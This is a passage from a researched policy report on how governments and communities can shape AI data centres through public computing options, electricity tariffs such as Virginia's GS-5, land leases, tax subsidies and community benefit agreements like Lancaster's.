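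A commons also represents only those who use the machine. The taxpayers who bought it and the people who live beside its power lines may never submit a job. They would need seats too, perhaps through their town governments, as on the Massachusetts advisory board. User control seems to suit a university cluster, where the members know one another and can judge each other's requests, better than a gigafactory, where much of the capacity belongs to paying customers who compete with each other.

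### The case for a public option

Sanders and Schneier call their proposal an AI public option, after the American idea of a government health insurance plan that would compete with private ones. Public institutions would build and run models under democratic control, and companies would have to match or beat those models to win business. Sanders and Schneier would also tax the companies, for example through Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed excise on data centres' energy use. A government that came to depend on such a tax would still have some interest in the companies' prosperity.

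They distinguish public AI from "sovereign AI", the idea that every country should invest in infrastructure at home. They think large technology companies often use the term "sovereign AI" as a sales pitch to governments, which then pay without gaining control. The gigafactories fall between the two. The EU describes them as sovereign, and the public would have real vetoes, but private consortia would decide how to use most of the chips.

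Tan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with open-source software. Volunteers can improve an ordinary program on a laptop, but a large AI model needs expensive hardware to train, adapt or run. Tan and colleagues describe published models as a library that is free to enter but so large that most visitors must hire a private guide to find a book. The company that published a model can also stop releasing new versions or tighten the licence. Tan and colleagues therefore want governments, universities and other accountable institutions to fund and host open models throughout their lives, and private companies to make commitments about openness, safety and community control.

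Their evidence is that open projects have already done well on public machines. BigScience trained its BLOOM model on a French supercomputer, and the non-profit LAION used German and Italian ones for models that link pictures to text. On release, some community-built models matched or beat those of closed laboratories. Most of these successes date from when a competitive model needed far less computing than it does now. Several contributors to the paper also work for organisations that would receive the funding, including the supercomputing centre at Jülich. The paper's account of what open models lack is still persuasive, because it doesn't depend on which organisations would provide what is missing.

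The recurring cost of answering questions is easy to underestimate. If a public service answered ten questions a day for each of five million people, at an assumed cost of a tenth of a cent per answer, it would spend €50,000 a day, or about €18 million a year. Governments are used to paying once for a supercomputer and sharing out a fixed number of computing hours. A public assistant would need a budget that grew with use, which finance ministries are much less willing to promise.

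### Chips, replacements and favoured firms

A publicly owned computing centre still depends on the companies that make its chips. Alps and JUPITER both run on Nvidia processors. The Commission has signed letters of intent for the gigafactories with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, all American companies. The EU relies on other countries for over 80 per cent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026).

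A foreign government can use this dependence by restricting exports, even when the supplier wants to sell. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, including Switzerland, Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before it took effect. The gigafactory tender encourages consortia to introduce European chips later, but requires only "credible plans" for European software. Joint purchasing could help a little more, because EuroHPC JU may negotiate processor contracts that every consortium can use, and one order for seven sites should get better terms than seven separate orders.

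Chips also lose their economic value long before the building does. Suppose a gigafactory costs €4.5 billion, the middle of EuroHPC JU's estimate, and 65 per cent of that is computing equipment that lasts six years. Google reports that share and lifetime for its own technical spending. Replacing the equipment would then cost nearly €500 million a year, or €3.4 billion a year for all seven sites. The public's third would be more than €1 billion a year indefinitely, and the states have yet to agree on the first round.

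Buying computing time appeals to finance ministries mainly because it passes this risk to the operator. But the purchase lasts only five years. After that, the public has no equipment and must negotiate again with a consortium that knows how much hospitals and universities have come to rely on it. The tender caps the price in the later phase at the original price per unit of performance. This protects the public if computing becomes more expensive, but if it becomes cheaper, the public may have to negotiate for a lower price.

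National favouritism is a further danger. Each government pays towards sites on its own territory, the sites must spread over at least seven countries, and the governments that back particular consortia also sit on the board that selects the winners. In Germany, the contenders include Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns Lidl, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität*. The requirement that Europeans control the coordinator narrows the field further.

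Independent experts and a financial institution assess the bids against published criteria, the Commission has its own votes, and a supplier that joins a consortium faces stricter conflict-of-interest rules. These safeguards help keep a hopeless bid from winning, but do less to stop the minister's preferred bid from being chosen over other decent ones. Favouritism may also influence who later gets computing time, where it is harder to see. Publishing who received time, how much, and for what purpose would let outsiders look for favouritism, as Paola Sapienza did with the loans of Italy's state banks.

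### What a rival facility changes at a private one

Owning a computing centre gives a government no authority over centres owned by others. If Switzerland doubled the size of its Alps supercomputer, Meta would still choose which models to train in Louisiana. A rival facility can influence private companies only through their customers, including the government itself.

Franklin Roosevelt made this argument for electricity in his 1932 presidential campaign, calling public power a "yardstick" that would show whether private utilities were overcharging. The Tennessee Valley Authority became the main example. Private companies near it cut their rates in the 1930s and sold more electricity. But rates were falling elsewhere too, and the companies complained that the Authority had cheap federal money, so it is hard to know how much of the fall the yardstick caused. Prices are also harder to compare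 for AI than for electricity, because electricity is the same whoever sells it, while some models make more mistakes than others.

The effect on an AI company's prices depends heavily on that difference in quality. Suppose a state agency buys AI services from a private company. The agency could instead use a public model for c a year, after a switching cost of s and a loss of quality that it values at q. The company can charge up to

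c + s + q

before the agency does better by leaving. If c is $6 million, s is $1 million and q is $2 million, the limit is $9 million. If the private model then improves and q rises to $6 million, the limit becomes $13 million, though the public model is no worse than before. A public option therefore loses its bargaining power if it stands still. It is strongest for tasks on which an adequate model is good enough, such as translating forms or sorting letters.

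The threat to leave also works only while the public machine has room. If the centre has capacity for five agencies, one agency can credibly threaten to leave, but fifty cannot all do so at once. A government negotiating for all fifty could partly get round this by moving whichever five the company least wanted to lose.

A fallback is useful even if nobody switches to it, because suppliers sometimes cut customers off. In 2025, after the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, he lost access to his Microsoft email, though Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. A public body that could move its essential work within days would be less vulnerable to losing access in this way.

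The same independence would remove a check on governments. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's demand for fewer restrictions on Claude, but a government with an equally capable model of its own would not need a company's agreement. The First Amendment would bind a government laboratory, but it restricts what the state may do to speakers and does not limit which weapons it may build. Citizens who wanted limits on military use would have to get them from Congress.

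A public laboratory would also do little about a race between companies. It could publish its safety tests and refuse to release a dangerous model, but its rivals could still release theirs. If the government judged the laboratory by how close it came to the best private models, it would have the same reason to hurry as the companies.

A public fallback probably increases control mainly by making a government's other powers easier to use. A regulator will hesitate to suspend a company's service if hospitals and tax offices would immediately stop working. If those institutions could move to a public system, the threat of suspension would be credible. For now, Europe would have to run their work on machines that research teams already use.

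## Conditions attached to electricity, land and public money

Data centres need a lot of electricity and a large site, and their developers usually ask for tax relief. Public bodies supply or regulate all of these, so they can set conditions without owning the equipment. As with General Motors and U.S. Steel, public bodies have the most leverage while the company still needs something from them.

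### How a regulator sets the price of power

In most of the United States, one utility delivers all the electricity in an area and must serve every customer there. Because customers cannot go elsewhere, a state commission sets its prices. The commission first decides how much the utility may collect in a year, R:

R = E + D + T + rB

Here E is running costs, D is depreciation, T is taxes, B is the cost of plants and power lines that the utility has not yet written off, and r is the rate of return investors may earn on B. The commission then divides R among classes of customers, such as households and factories, according to the costs each class causes.

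In November 2025 Virginia's regulator let Dominion Energy's shareholders earn 9.8 per cent on their investment, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025). Shareholders supply about 52 per cent of the capital, and if lenders supply the rest at 4.5 per cent, the average return on all the capital is about 7.3 per cent. A new $1 billion gas plant that Dominion wrote off over 40 years would then add $73 million in returns and $25 million in depreciation to the first year's bills, before fuel and taxes. Dominion serves about 450 data centres among its 2.7 million customers, according to American Action Forum's *Virginia's New Data Center Electricity Rate Class*. If the data centre that needed the plant never opened, the other customers would pay an average of about $36 each in the first year.

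Many Virginians told the regulator that households were already subsidising data centres, and Dominion's cost study gave this claim some support. In 2024 the company earned a return of 6.28 per cent from its largest users, less than from any other class except outdoor lighting, and 20.75 per cent from other large businesses. These figures depend on how the study splits the cost of shared plants, and the regulator has told Dominion to develop other methods.

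Citizens have more say in these cases than in most company decisions. Members of the public testified at the regulator's nine-day hearing, and the attorney general's consumer lawyers took part alongside Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The regulator granted Dominion an increase of $566 million for 2026 instead of the $822 million it wanted. Virginia's legislature elects the regulator's three commissioners, so voters choose them indirectly, whereas Georgia's voters elect theirs directly.

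### A bill under a large-load tariff

A large-load tariff is a standard contract for very large customers. It is mainly meant to make a data centre pay for the plants and lines a utility builds for it, even if the centre uses less power than promised. Such tariffs have become much more common since early 2025 (Martucci, 2026, *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*). CoBank, which lends to rural utilities, cites a count of 53 proposed or approved for 2025.

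Virginia's version, called GS-5, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers customers that contract for at least 25 megawatts and use at least three-quarters of their peak demand on average. They must sign 14-year contracts, which include up to four years to build up to full demand. They must pay for at least 85 per cent of the network capacity they reserve and 60 per cent of the generating capacity, even if they use less.

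*Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average charges at $244 a year per kilowatt of demand, plus 4.85 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table applies these rates to a data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and whose average use is 90 per cent of its peak.

| | Peak of 100 MW | Peak of 30 MW | Never opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand charge | $24.4 million | $14.6–20.7 million | $14.6–20.7 million |
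| Energy charge | $38.2 million | $11.5 million | None |
| Yearly bill | $62.6 million | $26.1–32.2 million | $14.6–20.7 million |
| Yearly bill without the minimum | $62.6 million | $18.8 million | None |

The ranges depend on how the $244 is split between power plants and the network. A customer that closed after six years would owe the minimum for the remaining eight, or $117 million to $166 million. Dominion also takes collateral of $1.5 million a megawatt, or $150 million here, though a customer with excellent credit could post as little as $45 million. It returns a fourteenth of the collateral each year. A customer can give up a fifth of its reserved capacity without charge, but only with three years' notice.

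The tariff protects other customers less than these sums suggest. A data centre may leave after 14 years, when Dominion still has to recover 65 per cent of the cost of a plant that it is writing off over 40 years. The contract and collateral rules apply only to customers who sign from January 2027, so developers had 13 months after the regulator's decision to sign on the old terms.

Ohio's regulator chose between two rival settlements. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others signed one, and the utility AEP Ohio, the regulator's staff and the state's consumer advocate signed the other. The regulator adopted the second, according to PUCO (2025). Under AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, a customer that reserves C megawatts, where C is between 75 and about 117, pays each month for at least

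57.5 + (C − 75) megawatts.

A 100-megawatt customer pays for at least 82.5 megawatts. For larger customers, the minimum is 85 per cent of what they reserve. They can leave early only after the fifth year at full demand, and must then pay three years of minimum charges, roughly what they would have owed by staying.

Other regulators have gone further. In April 2026 the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin (2026) lengthened the minimum contract proposed by the utility We Energies to 15 years, and lowered the size threshold for the terms from 500 megawatts to 100. In Oregon, data centres must pay for at least 90 per cent of the transmission and generation they reserve. The state's regulator, the Oregon PUC, will also let a data centre connect only once there is enough emissions-free power to supply it. The regulator can therefore delay a data centre's opening as well as set terms for what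 it pays.

### When the public owns the utility

A city-owned utility has no shareholders to pay, and its own board or the city council usually sets its prices. An electric cooperative's customers are its members and elect its directors. A data centre that uses half of a cooperative's electricity normally has one vote, the same as a household. Members can therefore vote out the directors who agreed to supply it, but the contract would still bind the new directors.

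Memphis is the best-known case of a public utility supplying an AI company. The city-owned Memphis Light, Gas and Water, which buys its power from the TVA, agreed in 2024 to supply xAI. The company paid for a new substation and promised to use less electricity when the grid was short of power. The city appoints the utility's board, so in principle voters could influence the decision through the city as well as through the TVA.

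In practice they had little chance to do so. Members of the city council learned of the project when the local chamber of commerce announced it. While xAI waited for enough power from the grid, it ran gas turbines on the site, and environmental lawyers counted 35 of them in early 2025. The county health department, not the utility, decided whether those turbines could stay, and in July it issued a permit for 15. A customer that generates its own power can avoid even strict terms set by a public utility.

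The TVA has since adopted its own large-load tariff and announced a $1.7 billion data centre deal under it (DiGangi, 2026, *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*). Public ownership has therefore not removed the need for the kind of contract that private utilities use. But the TVA both negotiates with the customer and answers to the public for the result, whereas in Virginia a private company negotiates and a separate regulator checks the terms.

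### Leases on federal land

In April 2025 the Department of Energy identified 16 of its sites as suitable for data centres. It later chose four for the first projects: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It asked developers to pay for building, running and dismantling the projects. In October 2025 the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres at five bases.

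By law, the tenant on a military lease must pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. The lease must also let the government cancel it at any time, unless the secretary responsible decides that omitting this power would serve national defence or the public interest. A developer planning to spend billions of dollars and its lenders will insist on omitting it. The public is therefore more likely to give up this power, the strongest the law gives it as landlord, than any other.

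For six months, federal policy included conditions on the AI models themselves. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to lease land for very large AI data centres. Tenants would have had to match their electricity use with clean power, meet security standards and assess the national security risks of models they developed there. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before any lease under it took effect. His replacement order focuses on faster permits and financial support for large projects.

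The AI Now Institute, a critic of the largest technology companies, wants Congress to close federal land to private data centres. As a fallback, its *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes that any data centre there be publicly owned and run by public research institutions. The conditions would ban using the machines for weapons research, predictive policing or immigration enforcement, among other purposes. The sites would have to run only on renewable energy at every hour, without diesel backup, and pay local governments the equivalent of full property taxes.

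Federal land is generally exempt from local zoning, but the Constitution lets Congress decide how that land is used. The AI Now Institute therefore proposes that Congress let states and towns reject a project that draws on their aquifers or power lines, which would give residents a veto they currently lack.

If the government owned these sites, it would decide what they compute, because it would also run the machines. But it would have to buy those machines, and Congress has not funded even the $2.6 billion research computing programme that its task force proposed. One large AI site costs more than that, and the ban on gas and nuclear power would make the sites more expensive. These conditions would probably keep most data centres off federal land, which is the institute's first preference.

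### Tax exemptions, loans and clawbacks

At least 36 states exempt data centres from sales tax on equipment. According to Virginia's accounts, its exemption cost about $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, up from less than $1 billion the year before. Texas raised its estimate of the 2025 cost of its exemption from $130 million to $1 billion in under two years, according to the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First. No complete national total exists, because several states do not publish what their exemptions cost.

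To qualify for Virginia's sales tax exemption, a company generally had to invest $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs. At the state's basic sales tax rate of 5.3 per cent, a 100-megawatt data centre that bought $3 billion of servers and replaced them every six years would save $159 million each time, or about $26 million a year. Feng and colleagues estimate that the new GS-5 tariff costs 1.42 cents a kilowatt-hour more than the older one, which would add about $11 million a year to the same data centre's electricity bill. The state would give up more than twice as much in tax as the new tariff adds in charges, though taxpayers bear the tax loss and the tariff protects electricity customers.

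A clawback makes a company repay a subsidy if it breaks its promises. Under a proportional clawback, a company that created 40 of the 50 promised jobs would repay a fifth of the $159 million, or about $32 million. Hiring ten more people would cost perhaps $1.5 million a year, so almost any company would hire them. But a clawback can only enforce what the legislature asked for, which in this case was 50 jobs in return for a very large exemption.

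The AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes barring subsidised companies from buying back their own shares with public money or accepting local tax breaks, and making them pay the full cost of their power supply. Companies that broke the conditions would automatically have to repay the subsidy. Officials would check wage records and audited utility bills rather than rely on companies' statements. The institute says many conditions in the CHIPS Act were not legally binding.

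Loans raise a different problem because the borrower is often not the company that benefits most. In November 2025 the Department of Energy backed a $1 billion loan to Constellation to restart its Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the power for 20 years. A lender can demand early repayment if Constellation breaks the loan's terms, but those terms do not bind Microsoft. Conditions on the joint venture that owns Hyperion would likewise not bind Meta. The AI Now Institute would therefore apply its conditions to parent companies and count all their subsidiaries and joint ventures together.

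The largest federal tax benefit for data centres has no conditions beyond buying qualifying equipment. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of servers from their taxable profits in the first year, instead of spreading it over several. They would otherwise get most of the same deductions later, so the benefit works like an interest-free loan. Congress gave it to every company that buys such equipment, so officials cannot withhold it from a data centre that disturbs nearby residents.

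### Figures on power and water

Residents can judge whether a company has kept its promises only if they know how much power and water each site uses. The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report both every year. Officials keep the figures for individual sites confidential and publish totals by country. Operators must also publish similar information but may leave out trade secrets, so residents may still not learn how much water a nearby data centre uses.

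American rules vary by state and town. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made data centres report their water use when they applied for business licences. The AI Now Institute proposes that every federally subsidised site report its water use, energy use and emissions monthly, and that companies that fail to do so lose their permits.

Local officials sometimes help keep the figures secret. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued the newspaper *The Oregonian* to avoid releasing Google's water records, and Google paid the city's legal costs. The city gave way after 13 months and released the records, which showed that Google's data centres used more than a quarter of all the water the city supplied.

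Secrecy agreements can begin long before a council votes. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found that 25 of 31 Virginia localities he examined had signed them with data centre developers. Companies have an ordinary reason to want secrecy, because land prices rise when a large buyer's name leaks. But an official who has signed an agreement may be unable to tell voters who the customer is until the council is about to vote. By then the developer has often bought the land, and the council has little time to negotiate.

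### Why conditions seldom reach the computing

None of the electricity terms above depends on what a data centre computes. A regulator must treat similar customers alike, and can set different terms only for reasons related to supplying them with power. Virginia's regulator justified GS-5 by the costs its customers cause and how they use power. A data centre that trains a dangerous model puts the same load on the grid as one that forecasts the weather, so a court would probably strike down a higher price for the first.

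Local governments face a similar limit. The Supreme Court has held that conditions on a building permit must relate to the harm the building would cause and be roughly proportionate to it. A county can require a data centre developer to widen a road or build a noise barrier, but it would struggle to require the developer to reserve a tenth of its servers for local schools, because a data centre does not cause a shortage of computing. Developers can still offer such access in contracts with residents.

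Governments have more freedom to set conditions when they give money or lease land, because a company can refuse the offer. Companies that take CHIPS Act money may have to repay all of it if they do certain joint research with "foreign entities of concern", which include some Chinese companies. This condition governs what a company does with its technology, and Biden's land order would have done something similar for AI models. But the government may not use subsidies to control a company's speech outside the subsidised project, so rules about a model's opinions would be much more open to legal challenge than rules about security.

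A public body may be able to stop all computing at a data centre even if it cannot choose which kinds to allow. A 2025 Texas law requires utilities to be able to cut off new customers that use 75 megawatts or more during a grid emergency, and Oregon can make a data centre wait for clean power. These powers can delay a training run without anyone knowing its purpose. They would be a clumsy way to control AI, because cutting power to a data centre would also cut off other services that run there, such as hospital records.

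### Whether tougher terms drive companies away

Prabhakar (2026), of the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Ohio, argues for gentler terms in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge*. He starts from the standard result in economics that a utility that must recover fixed costs does the least damage by charging the most to the customers who are least likely to leave. Households rarely move because of an electricity bill, but a data centre developer can choose Indiana or build its own power plant. He argues that if developers leave and the utility builds its new lines anyway, households alone will pay for them.

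His most striking evidence is that requests to AEP Ohio fell from 30,000 megawatts to 5,700 once developers had to commit money. Some developers may have gone elsewhere, but many probably never intended to build all they had asked for, since developers often request power in several places and then choose one. The drop doesn't show how many did each. The remaining 5,700 megawatts is more than nine times the roughly 600 that Ohio's data centres use today, so the tariff has hardly stopped growth.

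Prabhakar's comparison with other states also weakens his case. Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed settlements in Indiana, where the minimum payment is 80 per cent, compared with 85 in Ohio. He praises Virginia for attracting investment, but its regulator had by then approved a 14-year contract, longer than Ohio's. Companies seem willing to accept such terms when they want the site.

The costs suggest that a developer has much more reason to avoid a slow connection than a strict contract. Replacing $3 billion of servers every six years costs $500 million a year, and the electricity bill is about $63 million, including $11 million from GS-5. If the servers were already bought, a one-month delay would waste about $42 million. AEP Ohio refused new data centres for 28 months before its tariff began, and that probably deterred more of them than the tariff did. Prabhakar concedes that the delays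 are a problem, noting that a gas turbine on the site can be running in 12 to 18 months, while a grid connection can take four to five years.

Some companies have asked for such tariffs. Microsoft proposed one in Nevada that would make large customers pay for infrastructure built specifically for them (Wilden, 2026, *Microsoft seeks Nevada tariff to shield ratepayers from data center costs*). In North Carolina, several technology companies agreed with Duke Energy and customer groups on rules for projects of 50 megawatts or more (WSOC TV, 2026, *Data center companies agree with Duke Energy and customer advocates*). The companies may want to calm public opposition. Strict collateral rules also favour the richest companies. Ohio, for example, waives collateral for customers with high credit ratings and plenty of cash, which a small developer would not have.

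Tax breaks seem to affect location more than electricity terms do, at least in Virginia. The state legislature's auditors estimated in 2019 that 90 per cent of the investment by companies using the state's tax exemption for data centres would not have come without it. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed studies of business incentives in general and estimated that a typical incentive changes between 2 and 25 per cent of location decisions. The effect may well be larger for data centres, because they spend so much on taxable equipment and need few local workers. But if most states offer the same exemption, each gains little from it, and a state that ended it alone could lose investment to the others.

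Regulators sometimes weaken the conditions they propose. In September 2026, Texas dropped a non-refundable connection fee it had proposed in March and gave developers more time to start using their power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Utilities can also be slow to apply a strict law. Florida's public counsel, who represents customers, told a hearing that a proposal from Duke Energy Florida "doesn't attempt to comply" with the most basic provisions of the state's new data centre law (DiGangi, 2026, *Duke Energy Florida asks to punt on rate for large load customers*).

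A developer can sometimes escape a condition by moving a short distance. After opposition in Memphis, xAI expanded across the state line in Mississippi, where, the AI Now Institute points out, the same people still breathe the air. A national minimum standard would stop states from undercutting one another. The institute wants Congress to set one, let states be stricter, and halt new data centres until protections are in place. The Trump administration has instead planned a federal law that would override some state and local permitting rules for AI data centres. A town could then lose its power to set conditions even if its voters and council agreed on them.

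## Community benefit agreements for data centres

A community benefit agreement is a contract between a developer and the community near its project. The developer promises payments, jobs or limits on noise, and the community promises to support the project or at least stop opposing it. A local government, a coalition of residents' groups or both can sign for the community, according to Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development*. Because the developer consents to the terms, the agreement can cover things that a town could not lawfully demand as a condition of a building permit.

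Unlike a community benefit agreement, which is a contract, a zoning condition binds a developer whether or not it agrees. A development agreement is also a contract, but its main purpose is usually to protect the developer, because the local government promises not to change the building rules while the project is under way. The Court of Appeals of Maryland held in 2017 that the public need not get anything extra in return. A voluntary pledge commits only the company that makes it. *AI Data Center Developer Promises $10K Checks To Residents* (Leong, 2026) reports that a data centre developer in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, promised residents cheques for $10,000, which some locals called a bribe. If residents give nothing in return, a court would probably treat such an offer as a gift that the company may withdraw.

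In practice, community benefit agreements overlap with development agreements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten contracts between local governments and data centre developers. Only the one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, is labelled a community benefit agreement, and most of the others are development agreements that include some local benefits. Researchers had to file public records requests to get some of the contracts, according to the Federation's *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*. That helps explain why Cheuk (2026), in *‘An imperfect solution’ gains traction in data center fight*, reported in September that only one community seemed to have made such a deal.

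### Los Angeles, Brooklyn and Detroit

Data centre agreements are too new to have much of a track record, but developers have signed similar contracts for other projects since about 2000. The best-known was for a plan to build hotels, theatres and housing beside the Staples Center, a sports arena in Los Angeles. In 2001 the developer needed city approval and public subsidies, and wanted them before a sympathetic mayor left office that summer. About 30 community groups and several unions formed a coalition, which could support the project at public hearings or oppose it there and in court.

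The developer signed a contract with the coalition, promising at least $1 million for parks and that a fifth of the new homes would be affordable. The contract also set goals that 70 per cent of the permanent jobs would pay a living wage and that half would go to local people. The city put the terms into its own contract with the developer, so both the city and the groups could sue over a breach. A 2015 study by Leland Saito and Jonathan Truong found that the developer had largely kept its promises. But the local hiring term was weaker than it looks, because an employer that missed the goal could still comply by following agreed recruitment steps.

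The agreement for Atlantic Yards, an arena and housing project in Brooklyn, went much worse. The developer, Forest City Ratner, signed it with eight local groups in 2005. Several of them had little track record before the project, and some took money from the developer. Forest City promised to make half of 4,500 rental flats affordable, train construction workers and pay for an independent monitor. It never hired the monitor. In 2011 some of the trainees sued, alleging that the training scheme had not led to the union membership its organisers had promised.

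Forest City sold most of the project in 2014 to Greenland, a Chinese developer that later defaulted on loans secured by the unbuilt sites. A coalition that had not signed the 2005 agreement threatened a fair-housing lawsuit and, in 2014, won a firm state deadline of May 2025 for the affordable flats. After that, the developer would owe $2,000 a month for each missing flat. About 876 were missing, so the penalty came to roughly $1.75 million a month. State officials held off collecting it while they arranged for a new developer to take over.

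In 2016 Detroit voters approved an ordinance that made the process compulsory for projects worth at least $75 million that receive $1 million or more in city tax relief or discounted land. A nine-member neighbourhood council negotiates with the developer. Residents elect two members, the city's planning director picks four, and members of the city council pick three. The city then signs the contract and enforces it. Lisa Berglund's 2021 study of the first cases found that the neighbourhood councils had little time, information or bargaining power. They could ask for benefits but could not stop a project that offered too few.

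Detroit's own reports have rated most of the developers' promises as done or on schedule, but many are due only as buildings go up. For example, the developers of the District Detroit towers, including the Related Companies, promised benefits in 2023 that they valued at $167 million, but two years later they had barely begun to build.

The Los Angeles coalition did best, probably because it had its own members and money and could credibly delay the project. The Brooklyn groups depended on the developer, and the Detroit councils depend on the city. But three cases are too few to prove that independence made the difference, and the Los Angeles developer was also richer and luckier with its timing than the one in Brooklyn.

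### Four data centre agreements

The table gives the main terms of four agreements from 2025 and 2026. The Lancaster terms come from a November draft of the City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025). Most of the other terms come from the Federation's comparison.

| | Lancaster, Pennsylvania | St. Louis, Missouri | Festus, Missouri | Frederick County, Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
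| Money | $20 million | About $16 million | $45 million | Over $110 million |
| Noise | No louder than the existing background at homes and parks | No figure, but a yearly outside report | 60 decibels | 55 decibels |
| Water | 20,000 gallons a day per campus | Closed-loop cooling, no cap | A plan to follow later | 300,000 gallons of drinking water a day, once a recycled supply opens |
| Electricity | 100 per cent clean, certificates allowed | Half renewable within five years | No clean-energy target | No target |
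| Permanent jobs | About 300 expected, no minimum | About 200 projected, with damages for a shortfall | No commitment | Money for a training centre |
| If the developer defaults | City can seek a court order | Damages for missed jobs or tax revenue | Talks and mediation, then court | Non-binding arbitration, then damages |

Lancaster's agreement lasts 20 years, and Festus's payments run for ten. The Frederick figures come from a draft that the county published in September 2026. Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026) reports that the developer, Catellus, also agreed to reduce the planned development by nearly 20 per cent. Frederick's noise limit is 15 decibels below the 70 that the zoning would allow, which cuts the permitted sound energy to about a thirtieth.

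Lancaster's noise limit is also fairly strict. At a neighbour's home, each campus may be no louder than the quietest hour there before construction. A campus at that limit would make the quietest hour 3 decibels louder, a difference most people barely notice. Columbia Law School warns that the two campuses could each comply and still be too loud together, but few homes are likely to hear both because they are on different sides of the city. Enforcement is a bigger weakness. After a complaint, the city can ask an owner to check its noise only once every two years, and the owner takes the measurements.

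The clean-energy term is much weaker. Owners can meet it by buying certificates from renewable plants anywhere in the United States, and a ten-year supply contract satisfies it for all 20 years. An owner on the eastern campus that contracts for only 80 per cent clean power makes a single payment of $2.5 million. If its building used 100 megawatts on average, the remaining 20 per cent would be 1.75 million megawatt-hours over ten years. The payment would equal about $1.43 for each of those megawatt-hours, or about 3 per cent of the $48.50 energy charge under Virginia's new tariff. St. Louis requires even less. Columbia Law School notes that the developer there need only make "reasonable efforts" to reach its target.

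At least three of the ten agreements the Federation describes allow penalties if the developer hires too few people, contrary to its conclusion that none has binding job requirements. St. Louis can claim damages, El Paso can cut the developer's tax relief, and Warrenton, Missouri, can increase the payments the developer makes in place of taxes. The Federation is right that money gets far more attention than the effects on neighbours. Eight of the agreements include payments or contributions, but only five mention noise and six mention water.

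### What Lancaster gets each year

The developer of the Lancaster project, Chirisa Technology Parks, calls it an investment of more than $10 billion, according to MyChesCo's *Lancaster AI Hub Reports $80 Million Economic Boost, Thousands of Jobs Projected*. Spread over the 20-year term, the $20 million comes to

$20 million / 20 = $1 million a year,

or about $17 for each of the city's 58,000 residents. The whole sum is 0.2 per cent of the project's cost. This understates its value a little, because the city and a local foundation get the money early. If all of it came on the first day and earned 5 per cent, it could fund about $1.6 million a year for 20 years.

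Each of two buildings on the eastern campus brings a $10 million contribution, half when its owner secures construction finance and half when it opens. If the second building never goes ahead, the total falls to $10 million. The western campus, which would have about half of the floor space, brings no contribution of this kind.

The cost of delay might be a better comparison, since delay is the main thing a community can threaten. Suppose a developer has spent a tenth of the $10 billion when opponents sue, and it pays 7 per cent a year for capital. Each month of delay then costs it about $5.8 million, so the $20 million package is equivalent to about three and a half months of delay. An organised opposition could reasonably have asked for several times more.

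Lancaster gave up no city taxes in return for its community benefits. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will receive $18 million for a community fund but give a tax rebate valued at $529 million in the agreement, about 29 times as much. The payments in Festus depend on the developer receiving a tax exemption.

### Who monitors, and who can sue

The city enforces Lancaster's agreement. After a notice period, it can ask a court to order compliance and even to stop operations, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. A letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay, secures the $20 million, so the city does not have to sue if an instalment is missed. The draft bars anyone who did not sign from enforcing it, so neighbours cannot use the contract themselves if the owners break the noise limit and the city does nothing.

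Residents who cannot enforce a community benefit agreement could still rely on nuisance law. Residents of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, have sued over a low hum from a Microsoft data centre that they say lowers the value of their homes (Freedman, 2026, *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances*). The hum is hard to measure. A clear contractual limit on noise would help residents like these, but only if they had the right to enforce it.

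Residents had little part in negotiating Lancaster's terms. City officials worked them out with business representatives over several months, according to Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers*. The campaign group Lancaster Stands Up said it saw the text two days before the council voted. Six people will decide how to spend the foundation's half of the money. Two represent the owners, and none has to be an ordinary resident. Some local organisations welcomed the deal, including the Lancaster Chamber (2025), whose letter of support mentions better access to AI tools and education.

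An agreement can set a town's interests against those of its residents. Middlesex Township's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2026), an August draft from another Pennsylvania community, would give the township $14 million in six payments as a data centre campus is built. It sets no limits on noise, water or power. The developer's lawyers would hold the money in an account until all legal challenges to the project are resolved. Several challenges were already pending, including one against the township's rezoning. The township would therefore get its police substation and tax relief sooner if the people suing dropped their cases.

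### Saline Township, where the board said no

In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data centre. Two days later the landowners and the developer, Related Digital, an affiliate of the Related Companies, sued the township, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. They accused it of exclusionary zoning, which means unlawfully shutting out a legitimate use of land. The board of the township, which has 2,277 residents, settled within weeks.

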